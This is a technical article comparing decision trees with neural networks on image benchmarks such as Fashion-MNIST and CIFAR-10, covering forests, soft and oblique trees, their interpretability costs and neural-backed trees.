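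Parity is an extreme case. Let the input be $d$ pixels that are either black or white, and let the label say whether the number of white pixels is odd. If the path to a leaf leaves even one pixel untested, half of the inputs that reach the leaf are odd and half are even, so its prediction is right only half the time. A leaf can do better only if its path tests all $d$ pixels, and then it covers just one of the $2^d$ possible inputs. For an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, a tree therefore needs at least

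$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\, 2^d$$

leaves that each cover a single input, and an example for each. With 20 pixels and an error rate of 10%, this is about 839,000 examples, for a rule that fits in one sentence.

The labels of real photographs don't flip whenever one pixel changes, so we can't use this bound to predict the tree's 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But an object's position, size, colour and lighting all count as variations in the same sense, and the number of possible combinations multiplies with each one. A tree trained on a frog at the top left in bright light and another at the bottom right in shade has learned little that helps it recognise a frog at the bottom right in bright light.

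### The opposite question: can a network imitate a tree?

Networks have trouble with shapes that trees represent easily. In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) studies how hard it is for a network to imitate an axis-aligned tree. The networks have a single hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, or zero if the result is negative. The number of units is unlimited, but the total size of the weights is limited.

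Kumar measures complexity by Radon total variation, which corresponds to the smallest total weight with which such a network can represent a function. Each ReLU unit bends the function along one flat surface, and the measure adds up the bending in all directions. For a function $f$ of one variable that levels off at both ends, it is

$$\int |f''(x)|\, dx .$$

A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width $w$ changes its slope by $1/w$ at the bottom and again at the top, so its complexity is $2/w$. As $w$ shrinks to zero, the ramp approaches a hard threshold and its complexity grows without bound.

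The main result extends this to trees with any number of features. A two-class tree outputs 1 inside a set of boxes and 0 outside, and Kumar proves that this function has infinite complexity. Replacing each threshold with a ramp generally doesn't help if the tree tests more than one feature, and smooth S-shaped curves fail in the same way. Blurring the whole function with a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ does make the complexity finite, with the bound

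$$1.2\,\sqrt{d}\,\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,e}{\sigma}\right)^{d} \mathrm{Vol}(A),$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\mathrm{Vol}(A)$ is the total volume of the boxes. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and the volume held fixed, each additional feature multiplies the bound by about 38. This is only an upper bound, however, so it doesn't prove that the true complexity grows as quickly.

The difficulty largely disappears if the network only has to give the same labels as the tree. For a single box, Kumar constructs a smooth score of finite complexity that equals 1 inside the box and is lower everywhere else, so a threshold at 1 recovers the tree's decision exactly. For the score also to be close to the tree's 0 or 1 on average, the probability that a data point lies within a distance $t$ of a face of the box must stay below $Ct^\beta$ for some positive constants $C$ and $\beta$. Making the score sharper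 brings it closer to the tree but raises the bound on its complexity.

Kumar's theorem doesn't explain why trees fail on photographs. It concerns how hard it is for a network to copy a tree's sharp-edged output, while test accuracy depends only on the predicted labels. It also covers only networks with one hidden layer, and the experiments use synthetic boxes, not images. Which model has the advantage depends on the data, because shallow networks struggle to represent boxes and trees struggle to represent slanted boundaries.

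### What averaging many trees can do

Forests help because a single tree's prediction depends so heavily on its training sample. Suppose that the predictions of individual trees for some image have variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two trees have correlation $\rho$. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, give the variance of the average of $B$ trees as

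$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\,\sigma^2 .$$

The second term vanishes as the forest grows, but the first does not. With $\rho = 0.07$, a forest of 100 trees has about 8% of the variance of a single tree, and no number of additional trees can bring it below 7%. (The formula applies to averages of numbers, such as class probabilities. Majority votes behave less neatly.)

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *When do Random Forests work?*, measured these quantities on simulated data with five features and as much noise as signal. They compared forests with bagging, which also trains each tree on a random sample but lets every split use any feature. Individual trees had a variance of 7.03 under both methods. Averaging 500 trees reduced this to 1.06 for bagging, where the correlation between trees was 0.15, and to 0.53 for forests, where it was 0.07. But restricting the choice of features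 raised the squared bias, the part of the error that remains after averaging over all possible training sets, from 0.66 to 1.13, so the forest's total error was only about 1% lower than bagging's.

The correlation between trees never falls to zero. In *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, O'Connell (2026) attributes the remaining correlation to trees reusing the same training examples and independently arriving at similar splits. The second cause persists even if no two trees share an example. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) likewise shows that averaging removes only the variance from the random choices made while growing the trees and leaves the variance due to the training set.

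Bias is the more serious limit on photographs. Revelas and colleagues prove that an ensemble of this kind has the same bias as any one of its trees. If a single tree gives shifted frogs an average score of 0.1 for "frog", a thousand trees also give them an average of 0.1, with less variation. The simulations showed lower bias when the inputs were correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. But by the same proof, the individual trees must already have this lower bias, so averaging cannot be its source.

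Bengio and colleagues nevertheless recommended forests over single trees because a forest can make a sensible prediction for a combination of leaves that never occurred in training. Three trees with four leaves each can sort inputs into up to $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ combinations, but only the twelve leaves need training examples.

Boosting improves on a forest by growing each new tree to reduce the remaining bias. In a comparison by Hastie and colleagues, boosting easily beat the forest on a simulated problem with ten features and a spherical boundary between the classes. A sum of very small trees can also compare pixels with few tests. It can add a point for each of 25 thresholds that pixel A exceeds and subtract a point for each that pixel B exceeds. Including a third pixel requires only another 25 one-test trees, whereas in a single tree it multiplies the number of boxes.

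But neither method computes a feature that works at every position. If a tree in the ensemble learns to detect an edge between pixels 5 and 6, this doesn't help any tree detect the same edge between pixels 15 and 16. The ensemble has to learn that edge separately, from training images that have an edge there.

### Why clothes are easier than CIFAR-10

Xiao and colleagues removed most of the variation in position, size and colour when they prepared the Fashion-MNIST images, so a pixel between the trouser legs means nearly the same thing in every picture. A single tree's remaining errors come largely from its instability and coarse boundaries, both of which ensembles can reduce. This would explain why XGBoost closes a larger share of the gap on Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

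Bertsimas and colleagues offer other explanations for the difficulty of CIFAR-10, including its low image quality and number of classes. Neither can be the main reason, because a single tree gets 80% of Fashion-MNIST images right, though that dataset also has ten classes and its images are even smaller. To support their explanations, they report that their convolutional trees did much better when separating one class from the rest, but they measured how well the trees ranked images, which is not comparable with accuracy on ten classes.

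Their results on Celeb-A, a set of celebrity photographs, suggest that the subject's position in the image matters more than whether the image is a photograph. An ordinary CART tree distinguished men from women with 85.18% accuracy, a random forest with 92.45% and XGBoost with 96.45%. Guessing would score 50%, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for ten classes. Still, XGBoost came within 0.6 points of their best convolutional tree, whereas on CIFAR-10 it was 13 points behind. The fixed weights in some nodes of a convolutional tree line up with the eyes and in others with the nose and mouth, which suggests that the faces occupy roughly the same place in each picture.

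The CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 *Drosophila* benchmark give a rough idea of how much each weakness lowers accuracy. A network without convolutions can use slanted boundaries and learns from all images at once, but like a tree, it has to learn each pattern separately at every position. It scored 22 points higher than the single tree. LeNet, which applies the same filters everywhere, gained another 18 points, and the much deeper ResNet-18 gained 13 more. These models also differ in other ways, so the gains may not come only from fixing these weaknesses. They fit another suggestion by Bertsimas and colleagues, that good results on CIFAR-10 require several convolutional layers, each working on the features from the one before.

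## How much accuracy returns when each split can use the whole image?

A tree whose splits weigh every pixel reaches about 91% on Fashion-MNIST and 53% on CIFAR-10, compared with 80% and 30% for a tree that tests single pixels. If each split also applies a small convolutional filter, the scores rise to 92% and 69%, which closes more than half of the gap between the single-pixel tree and a deep network on both datasets. But the whole-image trees with these scores contain millions of weights and average the predictions of many leaves, so nobody can trace an image through them as in an ordinary tree. Smaller trees that send each image down a single path get 80–86% on Fashion-MNIST.

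### Soft splits and distillation

Oblique splits are hard to learn because gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, can't train a yes/no test. Gradient descent changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, but a slight change to a yes/no test usually leaves every training image on the same side as before, so the loss stays the same. A soft tree avoids this problem by sending each image down both branches, in proportions that vary smoothly with the weights.

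Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained such trees on the handwritten digits of MNIST. At node $i$, the share of image $\mathbf{x}$ that goes right is

$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{w}_i^\top \mathbf{x} + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ has one weight per pixel, $b_i$ is a constant and $\beta$ sets how sharp the split is. If the expression in the inner brackets equals 2, 88% of the image goes right at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.99% at $\beta = 5$.

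The weight of a leaf is the product of the shares along its path. If the root sends 0.8 of an image right, the right-hand node sends 0.9 of its share right, and the left-hand node splits its share evenly, the four leaves have weights of 0.72, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.10. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class, and the tree can either average all four leaves by weight or use only the leaf with 0.72. Frosst and Hinton found averaging slightly more accurate, but they used the single leaf because explaining it involves only the eight filters on its path, whereas explaining an average in a tree of depth 8 would involve all 255.

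Training adjusts all the weights at once to reduce the cross-entropy between each leaf's probabilities and the correct answer, weighted by the probability that the image reaches that leaf. The published formula also takes the logarithm of this sum, presumably by mistake, since the sum is negative and its logarithm would be undefined. Frosst and Hinton also had to penalise nodes that sent almost everything down one branch, because these tended to get stuck early in training, since $\sigma$ is nearly flat at its ends. They halved the penalty at each level down the tree, because a node near the bottom may deal with only two classes in unequal numbers.

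A soft tree of depth 8 trained on the labels got at most 94.45% on MNIST, while a small convolutional network got 99.21%. Frosst and Hinton then used distillation, training one model to imitate another's predicted probabilities. For an unclear 3, the network might give 90% to "3" and 8% to "8", which gives the tree more information than the label alone. This helps most in the lower nodes, which have few images to train on. With targets that combined the labels and the network's predictions, the tree reached 96.76%. Its errors on the 10,000 test images fell from 555 to 324, compared with 79 for the network.

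Distillation closed about half of the accuracy gap on MNIST but much less on Letter, a dataset of numerical measurements of printed capitals. On Letter, it raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, while the networks the tree imitated scored 95.9%.

Part of this gain may have made up for poor training. In *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) train hard oblique trees, in which every input takes one path, without softening them first. They write the tree as a network of ReLU units in which each trainable weight matches one weight of the tree, and prove that the two always give the same label. Gradient descent on the network therefore trains the tree. Their trees of depth 8 averaged 96.16% on MNIST with no network to imitate, 0.6 points below the distilled soft tree. On Letter they reached 89.19% at depth 10, about eight points above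 the distilled tree of depth 9. The two teams may have divided the Letter data differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Richer splits and linear leaves

Bertsimas and colleagues extended soft trees in their 2024 paper in two ways: they allowed convolutional splits, and they replaced the fixed probabilities in the leaves with linear classifiers. They trained these "generalized soft trees" from the labels alone. For an image $\mathbf{x}$, the tree computes a score for each class:

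$$\Phi(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{A}_\ell \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_\ell), \qquad w_\ell(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{n \in L_\ell} \big(1-\sigma(f_n(\mathbf{x}))\big) \prod_{n \in R_\ell} \sigma(f_n(\mathbf{x})) .$$

Here $f_n$ is the function at node $n$, and $L_\ell$ and $R_\ell$ are the nodes where the path to leaf $\ell$ turns left and right. The weight $w_\ell$ is the same product of shares as before. The matrix $\mathbf{A}_\ell$ has one row per class and one column per pixel value, so each leaf uses the whole image again to score the ten classes, and all leaves contribute to the prediction.

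In a hyperplane tree, $f_n$ is a weighted sum of all the pixel values plus a constant. In a convolutional tree, each node applies one convolutional layer with pooling over 2×2 blocks, then takes a weighted sum of the resulting feature map. Each place in the map has its own weight in this sum, so the split tolerates shifts of about a pixel but still depends on where the object is. (Bertsimas and colleagues also describe a version that simply adds up the map, which would largely remove this dependence.)

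Two penalties control how the images spread over the leaves. The split penalty keeps the tree from leaving most of its leaves idle. If $P_\ell$ is the share of the total weight that leaf $\ell$ receives over all the images, and $|\mathcal{L}|$ is the number of leaves, one version of the penalty is

$$L_U = \sum_{\ell} \left(P_\ell - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\right)^2 .$$

A tree could make this zero by giving a sixteenth of every image to each of 16 leaves, which would make the prediction impossible to attribute to any of them. The sample penalty works against that by pushing the weights of each single image away from an even spread:

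$$L_S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell} \left[\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\log w_{i,\ell} + \left(1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\right)\log(1-w_{i,\ell})\right],$$

where $w_{i,\ell}$ is the weight of image $i$ in leaf $\ell$ and $N$ is the number of images. Training minimises the classification loss plus $\alpha_U L_U + \alpha_S L_S$, with the two factors $\alpha$ chosen by tuning. With 1,600 images and 16 leaves, both penalties favour a tree in which each leaf receives about 100 images, each almost whole.

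A full tree doubles its leaves with every level, so the best size may lie between two depths. The DeepTree algorithm therefore starts from a trained full tree and adds leaves one at a time:

1. Compute each leaf's loss, which is the sum of its errors on all the images, weighted by how much of each image it receives.
2. Pick the leaf with the largest loss, ignoring leaves that receive too little weight in total.
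3. Train a new split with two leaves to take its place, keeping the rest of the tree fixed.
4. Insert the new split, and retrain the whole tree every few rounds.

CART would instead try a split at every leaf and keep the best one. Here each trial takes about a second on a graphics processor, so trying every leaf of a large tree could take minutes per added leaf. A badly chosen leaf also does less harm than in CART, because both new leaves can copy the old leaf's linear function, which keeps the tree's output the same wherever the split falls.

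### How much accuracy came back

Bertsimas and colleagues trained five trees of each kind at every depth from 4 to 10. They then added 8 leaves to each tree of depth 4, 16 to each tree of depth 5 or 6, and 32 to each deeper tree. Each cell below shows the average test accuracy in percent before and after adding the leaves.

| Depth | Fashion-MNIST, hyperplane | Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, hyperplane | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
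|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.51 → 89.71 | 90.40 → 90.75 | 47.18 → 48.92 | 58.05 → 60.82 |
| 6 | 89.78 → 90.03 | 91.59 → 91.74 | 51.13 → 52.20 | 64.56 → 65.74 |
| 8 | 90.04 → 90.34 | 91.69 → 92.06 | 52.02 → 53.12 | 66.93 → 67.86 |
| 10 | 90.11 → 90.34 | 91.81 → 91.99 | 52.79 → 53.43 | 67.74 → 68.3 |

Depth hardly matters on Fashion-MNIST, where a hyperplane tree with 15 splits is within 0.6 points of one with 1,023. On CIFAR-10, going from depth 4 to depth 6 adds 6.5 points to the convolutional tree, but going from 8 to 10 adds only 0.8, so even deeper trees would probably not get far past 70%. The deep trees' accuracy may be a little lower than it could be, because Bertsimas and colleagues tuned the settings at depth 4 and reused them at every depth.

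Adding leaves to a tree often improved accuracy more than making the full tree deeper. Convolutional trees of depth 8 with 32 added leaves, 288 in total, were more accurate than full trees with 1,024 leaves on both datasets. However, the grown trees also had more rounds of training, so the added leaves may not account for all of the improvement.

The best hyperplane tree, chosen on held-out training images, got 90.55% on Fashion-MNIST and 53.29% on CIFAR-10. That closes 62% and 35% of the gap between an ordinary tree and the same reference networks as before (96.91% and 96.0%). The best convolutional tree got 92.21% and 68.64%, which closes 72% and 58% of the gap. On the celebrity photographs of Celeb-A, the best hyperplane tree got 95.67% and the best convolutional tree got 97.00%, about 10 and 12 points more than an ordinary tree.

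The splits are not responsible for all of this. Tanno, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Neural Trees*, list an error of 7.91% on MNIST for a linear classifier on the raw pixels. That classifier is equivalent to a generalized soft tree with one leaf and no splits, and its 92.09% is already six points better than the ordinary tree of Bertsimas and colleagues, which got 86.00%. Their best hyperplane tree got 98.61%, so almost half of its lead over the ordinary tree was available before the first split. Comparing trees of depth 8 on MNIST also suggests that the leaves matter:

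| Tree of depth 8 | Splits | Leaves | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosst and Hinton, from labels | Soft hyperplane | Fixed probabilities, one leaf used | 94.45% |
| Panda and colleagues | Hard hyperplane | Fixed label | 96.16% |
| Frosst and Hinton, distilled | Soft hyperplane | Fixed probabilities, one leaf used | 96.76% |
| Bertsimas and colleagues | Soft hyperplane | Linear, all leaves averaged | 98.27% |
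| Bertsimas and colleagues | Soft convolutional | Linear, all leaves averaged | 98.74% |

The averaged tree with linear leaves is 2.1 points more accurate than the hard tree, a larger gain than that from replacing hyperplane splits with convolutional ones. The training methods also differ, so we can't tell how much of the 2.1 points comes from the linear leaves and how much from the averaging.

A single tree can fit the MNIST training images perfectly, so fitting them is not the obstacle. In *A Geometrical Approach to Constructing Neural Networks for Perfect Training-set Classification*, Hajnal (2026) grew a hard oblique tree that labels all 60,000 training digits correctly with only 278 splits. At each node, the method looks for the hyperplane that separates the most pairs of images from different classes. Hajnal set out only to fit the training set and gives no test score. The trees of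 Panda and colleagues, with at most 255 splits, correctly classified 98.78% of their training images and 96.16% of new ones.

On CIFAR-10, the obstacle seems to be the lack of features built from other features, as Bertsimas and colleagues suggested. Tanno and colleagues trained soft trees with convolutional layers both inside the splits, where they route the image, and on the branches, where they transform it before passing it to the next node. They repeated the training with one of the two disabled. The three rows below use different settings for the size and number of layers.

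| Setting | Both | No splits | No layers on the branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.69% | 90.71% | 60.71% |
| B | 90.85% | 88.92% | 56.91% |
| C | 90.69% | 88.39% | 51.41% |

Removing the splits leaves an ordinary convolutional network and lowers accuracy by one to two points. If the layers on the branches are removed instead, every split and leaf starts again from the raw image, and accuracy falls by 31 to 39 points. Bertsimas and colleagues' trees also start from the raw image at every node, and their scores fit this pattern. The hyperplane tree is level with the network without convolutions in the *Drosophila* benchmark, which scores 52.60%, and the convolutional tree is slightly below LeNet's 70.87%.

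Adaptive neural trees come close to a deep network's accuracy because each path through them is a deep network. Panda and colleagues point out that the ones they trained on MNIST had only two decision nodes on average, which made them little more than convolutional networks with a few branches.

### What the trees gave up

An ordinary tree of depth 10 takes about 3,100 numbers to write down: a pixel and a threshold for each test, and a label for each leaf. One can count the weights of a hyperplane tree of the same depth from the definitions of Bertsimas and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, each split has 3,072 weights and a constant, and each leaf has ten times as many:

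$$1{,}023 \times 3{,}073 + 1{,}024 \times 10 \times 3{,}073 \approx 3.1 \text{ million} + 31.5 \text{ million} = 34.6 \text{ million}.$$

The next table compares this with some networks. The counts for the hyperplane trees and ResNet-18 are calculated from their layouts, and the others come from Tanno and colleagues.

| Model | Weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperplane tree, depth 4 | 0.54 million | 47.18% |
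| Hyperplane tree, depth 10 | 34.6 million | 52.79% |
| Adaptive neural tree, setting A | 1.4 million | 91.69% |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 93.57% |
| ResNet-18, usual training | 11.2 million | 96.0% |

The deep hyperplane tree has three times as many weights as ResNet-18 and makes almost twelve times as many errors. On Fashion-MNIST, a hyperplane tree of depth 10 averages 90.11% accuracy with 8.8 million weights. The WRN-40-4 network has almost exactly as many weights and scores 96.7%, and *DecisioNet* (2022) reports 92.7% for a network with fewer than a million. So the tree is not a simpler model in the sense of having fewer weights.

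The convolutional splits are much smaller than the hyperplane splits. With one 3×3 filter per node and a border of zeros around the image, a split on CIFAR-10 needs only about 285 weights, because pooling reduces the feature map to 16×16 positions. The convolutional tree's 15-point lead therefore doesn't come from extra weights. But its leaves are as large as before, so the tree still has about 32 million weights in total.

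Even if every image followed a single path, a reader would need about 31,000 multiplications for the ten splits and another 31,000 for the leaf, whereas an ordinary tree needs ten comparisons. The reader also can no longer name one condition that would change the label, because changing almost any pixel slightly shifts every weighted sum. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) warns that oblique rules become harder to interpret when they involve many features at once. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) calls shallow oblique trees easy to inspect, but its illustration has two features, while each split here uses 3,072.

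A person can display the weights of a split as a picture. *End-to-end Learning of Deterministic Decision Trees* (2017), which shows such pictures for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, gives the rule of thumb that an image is more likely to go right the better it matches the picture, and more likely to go left the better it matches the negative. Some pictures are easy to interpret. For example, one node in a depth-4 tree of Frosst and Hinton only has to separate 3s from 8s, and its picture highlights the two places where extra ink would close a 3 into an 8. Other pictures are less helpful. In an MNIST tree of Bertsimas and colleagues, the weights near the root form only a vague ring, and clearer structure appears only further down.

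Bertsimas and colleagues argue that their trees are still considerably more interpretable than deep networks, because each split works on the original image and the trees are shallow. Using the original image does seem to me to make a single split easier to interpret, but it doesn't help much with a whole prediction, which depends on all the splits and leaves together. *Soft Decision Tree classifier* (Shamir, 2025) presents a soft tree's ability to approximate several hard trees as an advantage, but a reader then has several trees to follow.

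### How many leaves share in a prediction?

Bertsimas and colleagues defined the $(k, \alpha)$-fraction to check whether the sample penalty makes single predictions easier to attribute. It is the share of validation images for which the $k$ highest-weighted leaves together hold at least a share $\alpha$ of the total weight. For an ordinary tree, it is 100% even with $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$. They measured the fraction for convolutional trees on CIFAR-10, with $\alpha = 1/2$ and a different $k$ for each depth.

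| Depth | Leaves counted | Images, no penalty | Images, with penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 of 16 | 10.3% | 85.2% | 58.62% | 60.58% |
| 6 | 15 of 64 | 6.8% | 85.6% | 65.47% | 65.77% |
| 8 | 50 of 256 | 44.1% | 82.5% | 67.54% | 66.14% |

Without the penalty, the depth-4 tree spread each prediction over many of its 16 leaves. For nine images in ten, the five leaves with the most weight held less than half of the total; five leaves would hold 31% if all had equal weight. Explaining even half of such a prediction takes at least six linear classifiers. The penalty removed much of this spread and also seems to have raised accuracy, by two points. A possible reason comes from the same paper's hospital data, where the splits learned much the same rule in a tree without the penalty but different rules in a tree with it.

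At depth 8, the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain, because each score comes from the single best tree and the accuracy of full trees of that depth varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The 0.3-point gain at depth 6 could easily be chance.

Half the weight is a lenient standard. A depth-4 tree passes if five leaves hold 10% each and the other eleven hold about 4.5% each, even though no leaf stands out. At depth 8, a reader may need to look at fifty leaves to account for half of a prediction, and for one image in six even fifty are not enough. Because $k$ grows faster than the depth, the three rows can't show whether weight is more or less concentrated in larger trees than in small ones.

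A more direct test is to send each image down only its most likely path and measure the lost accuracy. In the trees of Tanno and colleagues without layers on the branches, this lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.0 to 1.4 points. In the full adaptive neural trees, accuracy fell by at most 0.03 points, because training had pushed the probabilities at most splits close to 0 or 1. Hardening a soft tree can sometimes lose much more accuracy, though. When Panda and colleagues hardened adaptive neural trees on a dataset of satellite measurements, average accuracy over ten runs fell from 88.15% to 83.73%, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points, so some runs must have failed badly while others lost little. Training the tree with hard splits from the start avoids that risk.

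### Smaller trees with sparse splits

Another way to keep a split readable is to make most of its weights zero. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) does this with an algorithm called tree alternating optimization, or TAO, which starts from a tree of fixed shape and improves it node by node. At each node, TAO tries to send every image to the child whose subtree will label it correctly. It also adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many of them to zero. If all the weights at a node become zero, the split sends every image to the same child, so TAO removes it and the tree shrinks.

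Good, Kovach and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees*, also change the tree's shape during training. Their method learns a set of weighted sums of the pixels and grows a tree that tests one of these sums at each node. It then adjusts the weights by gradient descent, regrows the whole tree with a variant of CART, and repeats. To make the tree respond smoothly to the weights, the method treats each sum as spread over a small interval, so an image near a threshold goes partly down both branches. Switching this off after training gives hard splits.

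For images, Good and colleagues added a second penalty on differences between neighbouring weights, reasoning that smooth shapes are easier to understand than scattered pixels. They also fixed every threshold at zero. Positive weights are shown in red and negative ones in blue, so a reader of the MNIST tree only has to judge which colour the pen strokes match better. The researchers got Fashion-MNIST trees of four sizes by varying how strongly they pruned.

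| Splits | Average path length | Accuracy, soft splits | Accuracy, hard splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.97 | 80.59% | 80.24% |
| 20 | 4.69 | 84.39% | 83.64% |
| 98 | 6.24 | 86.69% | 85.86% |
| 2,209 | 11.55 | 86.75% | 84.72% |

A tree with eight of these splits is as accurate on Fashion-MNIST as the best ordinary trees, which can have hundreds of splits. This suggests that much of an ordinary tree's size goes into approximating a few slanted boundaries. With 20 splits, the tree is about as accurate as the untrained crowd workers, and an average image goes through fewer than five tests. The best hard tree has 98 splits and closes about a third of the gap to a deep network, roughly half as much as the best hyperplane tree of Bertsimas and colleagues. Adding splits beyond 98 made the hard tree less accurate.

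Good and colleagues compared their MNIST trees with TAO's. Their smallest tree scored 92.19% with 9 splits, while a TAO tree with 16 splits scored 89.81%. Their most accurate hard tree scored 96.10%, compared with 94.31% for TAO. Panda and colleagues cite a higher TAO score, 95.05%, which would reduce that last gap to about one point. Panda and colleagues' own hard trees match Good and colleagues' best score, but were trained without a penalty that makes the splits sparse.

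The Fashion-MNIST tree with 20 splits also has a sensible structure, with separate subtrees for tops, bottoms, shoes and bags, and branches within the tops for sleeve length and collar shape. Good and colleagues credit the repeated use of CART, whose greedy splits separate the easiest groups near the root. If a T-shirt ends up in the neighbouring leaf for dresses, the leaf's position shows that the tree correctly sorted it as a top without long sleeves, then wrongly as a sleeveless one. An ordinary tree of pixel tests rarely allows this kind of explanation. However, the explanation relies on branch names that were added after looking at the garments in the leaves. The tree itself only compares weighted sums with zero, and when a sum is close to zero, a person is unlikely to be able to tell by eye which side an image falls on.

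Good and colleagues describe MNIST and Fashion-MNIST as simple image classification and leave harder images to future work. Panda and colleagues consider their own hard oblique trees unsuitable for high-dimensional inputs such as images, because a tree would need so many leaves to capture complex shapes that it would lose its advantages.

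## Does a tree on top of a neural network close the gap?

Putting a tree on top of a neural network closes almost all of the accuracy gap. A tree that takes its inputs from a deep network instead of from pixels reaches 94.8% on CIFAR-10, within 0.2 points of the network itself. A reader can follow how the tree gets from those inputs to a label, but the inputs are features computed from the photograph by the network's backbone (all the layers before the last), and nobody can follow that computation.

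### How a neural-backed tree works

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) turns the last layer of an ordinary network into a "neural-backed decision tree". That layer holds one list of weights for each class. The network scores each class by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results, then picks the class with the highest score. *NBDT* keeps the layers and arranges the lists of weights in a tree.

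This invented example has four classes and three features, whereas a ResNet-18 produces 512. The backbone turns a photograph of a car into the features (0.05, 0.2, 1.5).

| Class | Weights | Score | Probability in the network | Probability in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 1, 0) | 0.3 | 21% | 0.55 × 0.60 = 33% |
| Dog | (2, −1, 0) | −0.1 | 14% | 0.55 × 0.40 = 22% |
| Car | (−2, 0, 1) | 1.4 | 62% | 0.45 × 0.95 = 43% |
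| Truck | (−2, 0, −1) | −1.6 | 3% | 0.45 × 0.05 = 2% |

The shape of the tree comes from clustering the weights. The method scales each class's list of weights to length 1, then repeatedly merges the two closest classes or groups. Cat and dog are 0.89 apart, and so are car and truck, while each animal is 1.90 from each vehicle. The root therefore has one branch for the animals and one for the vehicles.

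Each inner node gets the average of the weights of the classes below it. This gives (2, 0, 0) for the animals and (−2, 0, 0) for the vehicles, so the photograph scores 0.1 on the first branch and −0.1 on the second. A softmax turns the scores of a node's branches into probabilities. With two branches, it is the function $\sigma$ from the soft trees applied to the difference between the scores, so the first branch gets a probability of $\sigma(0.2) = 0.55$. The same calculation gives cat a probability of 0.60 against dog, and car 0.95 against truck.

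As in a soft tree, the probability of each class is the product of the branch probabilities along its path. The tree predicts the class with the highest probability, here "car". Following only the more likely branch at each node would have led to "cat", because the root slightly favours the animals. Comparing all the paths lets a confident decision lower down outweigh an uncertain one at the root.

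The root went wrong because of the averaging. The photograph looks so little like a truck that the truck's score of −1.6 cancels the car's 1.4. Ordinary training separates the single classes, but nothing in it makes the average of the vehicle scores higher for a car. Wan and colleagues therefore train the network again with a second term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_t \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{network}} + \omega_t \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{tree}} .$$

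Both terms are cross-entropies, one computed from the network's usual probabilities and the other from the tree's. In the example, the tree's term is $-\ln 0.43 = 0.85$, of which 0.80 comes from the root and 0.05 from the choice between car and truck, so training would mostly correct the root. The factor $\omega_t$ starts at zero and grows during training, because the tree's averages are meaningless while the weights are nearly random.

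### Most of the gap lies in the features

Wan and colleagues compared their tree with the plain network and with other trees that use a ResNet-18's features. CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, has 100 classes, and TinyImageNet has 200.

| Model with a ResNet-18 backbone | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 94.97% | 75.92% | 64.13% |
| Neural-backed tree, all paths | 94.82% | 77.09% | 64.23% |
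| Neural-backed tree, one path | 94.50% | 74.29% | 61.60% |
| Neural-backed tree, all paths, no tree loss | 94.38% | 61.93% | 45.51% |
| Ordinary tree on the features | 93.97% | 64.45% | 52.09% |
| Oblique tree on the features | 94.33% | 38.67% | 15.63% |

On CIFAR-10, even the ordinary tree scores only one point below the network. The tuned CART tree of Bertsimas and colleagues, which splits on pixels, scored 30.46% on the same dataset. Replacing the pixels with neural features recovers about 63.5 of the 64.5 points between that tree and this network. The two trees come from different papers, but no plausible difference in tuning would change the conclusion that nearly all of the gap on CIFAR-10 comes from the features.

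With 100 classes, the ordinary tree falls 11 points behind the network. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations: a classic tree cannot recover from an early mistake, and a tree built from the training data overfits. Early mistakes seem to be the smaller problem, since the neural-backed tree loses only 2.8 points on CIFAR-100 when it follows a single path. Overfitting would explain why the oblique tree, which has many more weights to adjust at each split, does far worse.

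The row without the tree loss suggests another reason. On CIFAR-100, that version of the neural-backed tree scores below the ordinary tree, so the clustered hierarchy is not enough by itself. The backbone learned features for comparing 100 classes at once, and those features may not include any simple test that separates one half of the classes from the other. With ten classes, the features separate the classes so well that every tree in the table works. With more classes, the network has to learn features that suit the tree, but the ordinary tree apparently used features from a network that had already been trained.

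The tree loss also explains why the neural-backed tree beats the original network on CIFAR-100. The loss improves the network's features, and classifying with a tree adds little or nothing to accuracy. When Wan and colleagues trained the network with that loss but classified images with its normal last layer, it scored 76.96%, almost the same as the tree. On TinyImageNet, the normal last layer scored 66.55%, more than two points above the tree.

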